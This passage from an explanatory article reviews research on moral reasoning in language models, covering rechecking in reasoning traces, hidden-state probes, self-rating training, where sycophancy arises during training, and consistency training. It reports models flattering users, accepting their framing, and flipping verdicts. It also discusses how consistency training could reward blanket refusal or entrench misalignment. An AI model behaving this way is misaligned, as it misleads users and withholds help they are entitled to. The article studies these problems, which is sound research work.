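Three of the four reasoning models in the Reddit study make their reasoning traces visible. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to search 9,831 traces for signs of rechecking, such as comparing the conclusion with the facts or reconsidering a first impression, and found them in 45.8%. Verdicts agreed across the three answer formats 37.9% of the time when the traces showed rechecking under every format, and 76.2% of the time when they showed none.

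Hard dilemmas could produce this gap even if rechecking had no effect. Suppose a model faces 50 hard dilemmas and 50 easy ones, and rechecks its reasoning on 40 of the hard ones and 10 of the easy ones. Its verdicts agree across formats on 35% of the hard dilemmas and 80% of the easy ones, whether or not it rechecks. Its verdicts would then agree on 44% of the dilemmas it rechecked and 71% of the others. Rechecking could even make verdicts steadier and still look harmful, just as people who have recently seen a doctor are less healthy on average than those who haven't.

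Some evidence suggests that the dilemmas themselves prompt the rechecking. When one model rechecked its reasoning on a scenario, other models did so on the same scenario 85.2% of the time. But if that figure counts cases where at least one of the other two models rechecked, chance alone would give about 70%, so the pattern may be weaker than it looks.

The study is less careful about QwQ-32B, which rechecked most often and gave the least steady verdicts. It calls this model's reasoning "performative" because the traces keep returning to alternatives with phrases like "but wait". The label may be right, but one unsteady model can't show that the extra rechecking achieved nothing. Researchers could test this by stopping a trace just before the rechecking starts, asking for a verdict, and comparing it with the verdict from the finished trace. Repeating this many times on the same dilemmas would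 show whether rechecking makes verdicts more or less varied.

The uncertainty view predicts that models will recheck mainly on hard cases. This pattern is weak evidence for the view, because people also write "on the other hand" more often about contested questions, and a model could have learned the habit from them.

### What researchers can read inside a model

Because a trace may not show what determined the verdict, Huang and colleagues also examined *hidden states*, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes each token.

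GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B first judged 1,200 scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, according to how much the reasoning drew on each. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of moves from one step to the next, and stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of answers. But a leading theory typically received only about 35 points, so many of these changes were probably shifts of emphasis. Human readers rated the answers about equally coherent however often the leading theory changed, although the rating form may have been too crude to detect a difference.

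To find traces of the theories in the hidden states of Llama and Qwen, the researchers used a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts how the points will divide:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the end of a step, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted on some scenarios and tested on others. Compared with guessing the usual division for that step, the best probe reduced error by 22% for Llama and 17% for Qwen. The hidden states therefore contain some information about which theory the model is using.

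The probe results don't show that the theory led to the verdict. The researchers read each hidden state after the model had written the step, so the probe may just be detecting words such as "duty" or "consequences" in the text the model had just written. The evidence of moral reasoning would be much better if a probe could predict, before the model wrote anything, how sensitive the final verdict would be to new facts.

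Huang and colleagues tested the role of the hidden states more directly by altering them. The accuracy advantage of answers that kept to one theory then grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, but fell from 1.3 to −0.2 points in Llama. The altered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unaltered ones, which could have changed the results. By contrast, the earlier experiment that steered a small model's sensitivity to context moved its verdicts in the intended direction.

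Persuasive messages changed 88.3% of the answers that switched between moral theories, compared with 68.3% of those that kept to one. Two-thirds of the gap came from arguments about consequences, which changed 80% of the switching answers and 40% of the others. Appeals to authority changed nearly all answers in both groups. The test used only 40 answers, and hard dilemmas could again explain both the switching and the changed answers.

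### A model trained on its own ratings

If good arguments lead to good judgments, rewarding a model for arguing well should improve its verdicts. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, published in October 2026. The training worked as follows:

1. A larger model found moral conflicts in four nineteenth-century novels. A logic program kept the 156 conflicts in which a character could fulfill either of two duties but not both.
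2. Gemma 4 4B, a small model, wrote eight answers to each conflict, arguing from an ethical theory that the prompt had assigned.
3. The same model compared the answers in pairs and chose the better argument. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice that depended on the order counted as a tie.
4. Training adjusted the model so that it would write more answers like the winners.

This training did not reward correct verdicts, or even consistent ones. The researchers then tested the trained model on other moral questions. They also tested the original model with four worked examples in its prompt and no extra training.

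| | Original model | After training | Four chosen examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flipped when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Quarrels in which it cleared both narrators (moral sycophancy) | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Posts whose framing it accepted without question | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | – |
| Fables whose moral it identified | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

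Training more than halved the flips but barely changed how often the model sided with both narrators. One reason may be that the model mainly became more decisive. It used "must" and "should" much more often, and the share of its advice that was indirect fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Strong preferences are harder to overturn, so a model can flip less often just by favoring its first choice more strongly, even if that choice is no better than before.

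The trained model wasn't steadier on every task. When it compared other people's arguments, its preference depended on the order of the arguments 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%.

Longer reasoning didn't make the model less likely to accept the user's framing. In another version of the training, the researchers also let the rewards shape the model's private reasoning. On the advice posts, the model trained this way averaged 462 words of reasoning instead of 343, but it accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often. The paper suggests that a model under pressure to reach a verdict uses the premise that is easiest to find, which is the one in the prompt.

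The four chosen examples reduced both flips and moral sycophancy more than training did. Random examples also reduced the flips but not the sycophancy, so the content of the chosen examples must have mattered. The drawback of the chosen examples was that the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts and called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from five.

The paper's title is a fair summary, but its evidence is limited. A model that clears both narrators may be lenient rather than flattering them, and finding the moral of a fable partly tests reading comprehension. The researchers trained only one small model, with one run per version. They rewarded arguments rather than consistency, so the experiment doesn't show what training directly for consistency would do.

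### Where agreement with users begins

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that models learn it from people's preferences between replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on three small models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. These models learned to continue text, then went through *instruction tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, and then learned from preferences.

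The researchers ran three tests at each stage: one in which users disputed correct factual answers, one that measured agreement with users' opinions, and the ELEPHANT test of advice. After instruction tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

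| Model and behavior | Text only | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B agrees with the user's opinion | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B agrees | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B agrees | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B clears both narrators | 0.1% | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B clears both | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
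| Tülu 3 8B clears both | 76.3% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The 92% figure somewhat overstates how early agreement develops, because a neutral model would still agree with the user's opinion half the time. After instruction tuning, OLMo had developed only about two-thirds of its final agreement above that 50% baseline. Most of the rest came from a last training stage that rewarded it for solving tasks with checkable answers, which has no obvious connection to pleasing users.

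These results weaken the version of the accommodation view in which models agree with users mainly because human raters rewarded them for it. The broader view still stands, because the models do fit their answers to the user. They agreed with users about 72% of the time before any chatbot training, probably because text that introduces someone and their opinions tends to continue with similar opinions. Accommodation may therefore begin as pattern matching, and changing only the training based on human ratings is unlikely to remove it.

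Preference training could still be an indirect cause. Larger models that had already gone through preference training generated much of the instruction-tuning data, so the small models may have learned their behavior from it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and that larger models might behave differently.

They also looked for sycophancy inside the models by subtracting the internal activity for answers that disagreed with the user from the activity for answers that agreed. Adding this difference to a model's activity as it replied more than doubled SmolLM3's sycophancy score and nearly doubled Tülu's, but hardly changed OLMo's. In large amounts, it also made models answer "Agree" when siding with the user meant answering "Disagree". The difference therefore seems to reflect both a tendency to agree with the user and a tendency to write the word "agree".

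The rates for clearing both narrators have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues dismiss the figures for the text-only models because those models gave almost the same label to every post. But the released version of Tülu 3 also cleared the narrator in 99.4% of the posts where Reddit had blamed them. A model that clears nearly every narrator may do so regardless of who is asking.

### Consistency without an answer key

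Tülu 3 would probably pass most consistency tests on those quarrels, since rewording rarely changes an answer that a model gives to everyone. Some researchers still think consistency can reveal how well a model reasons about questions with no answer key. Caspar Oesterheld points out that people disagree about whether insects are conscious, but agree that a model's answer shouldn't depend on the wording of the question. Logic provides other checks. For example, a model's probability that eating meat is wrong should be at least as high as its probability that eating meat is wrong *and* should be illegal. Software can run many such checks without anyone having to decide whether eating meat is wrong.

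Developers could also use these checks in training. Ordinary training scores each reply separately, so it can't detect that a model gave two users opposite verdicts on the same quarrel. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, propose scoring related replies together. In one version, training maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

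Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary score for good replies from a model with settings $\theta$. The consistency score $\phi$ is 0 if a set of replies is consistent and −1 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

A model that follows a fixed rule such as "always refuse" is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues accept that training for consistency alone could make models overly cautious, so they keep the ordinary score in the formula. Suppose useful replies get 1 on that score and refusals get 0, and a model that gives useful replies contradicts itself in 10% of cases. Its total is 1 − 0.1λ, where λ is the weight on consistency, while a model that always refuses gets 0. Refusing scores higher only if λ is above 10, so developers can avoid rewarding constant refusal by not giving consistency too much weight.

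A program that always replies "keep your promise" is harder to rule out, because many users would find that reply helpful. The consistency score can penalize it by including changes that *should* alter the verdict, but someone has to decide which changes those are. That decision is a moral judgment, so consistency training can reduce the need for an answer key in ethics but can't remove it.

Oesterheld dealt with fixed answers by changing the measure. In a preliminary experiment, models rated arguments from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which covers questions that people can make progress on only by argument, including ethical ones. Models rated 398 of the arguments again after slight rewording. Inconsistency was then

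$$\frac{\text{average of } (\bar{X} - \bar{Y})^2}{\text{variance of the model's ratings}}$$

where $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$ are the model's expected ratings of the two wordings. A model that gave every argument nearly the same rating would have a tiny numerator, but its denominator would be tiny too, so it would gain nothing. The measure still has a loophole, as Oesterheld notes, because a model can raise the denominator by giving more extreme ratings.

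If consistency is a sign of competence, the more consistent models should rate arguments more like experts do. Across 32 models, inconsistency and disagreement with the experts correlated at 0.38, or 0.19 with one outlier included. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap model, was among the most consistent. A more useful test is whether making the same model more consistent also makes it more competent. Across 116 combinations of prompt and temperature for GPT-5 Nano, the correlation was 0.24, and across 105 for Claude Haiku 3 it was close to zero. Measurement error would weaken these correlations, so the true relationship may be stronger. At 0.24, though, consistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in competence, which makes it a poor target for training.

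Consistency training may also strengthen whatever tendencies a model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani applied seven training methods to 108 models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, and the outcomes varied significantly. Pres and colleagues cite this work as evidence that consistency training can amplify sycophancy.

Inconsistent answers are stronger evidence against a model's reasoning than consistent answers are in its favor. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, people can't by default trust its reasoning about them. They don't treat consistency as proof of good reasoning. It counts for only 20% of their index, while judging arguments as experts do counts for 60%. When GPT-4 refused to answer some of the consistency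 questions fully, they marked its data as incomplete instead of giving it credit for avoiding contradiction.
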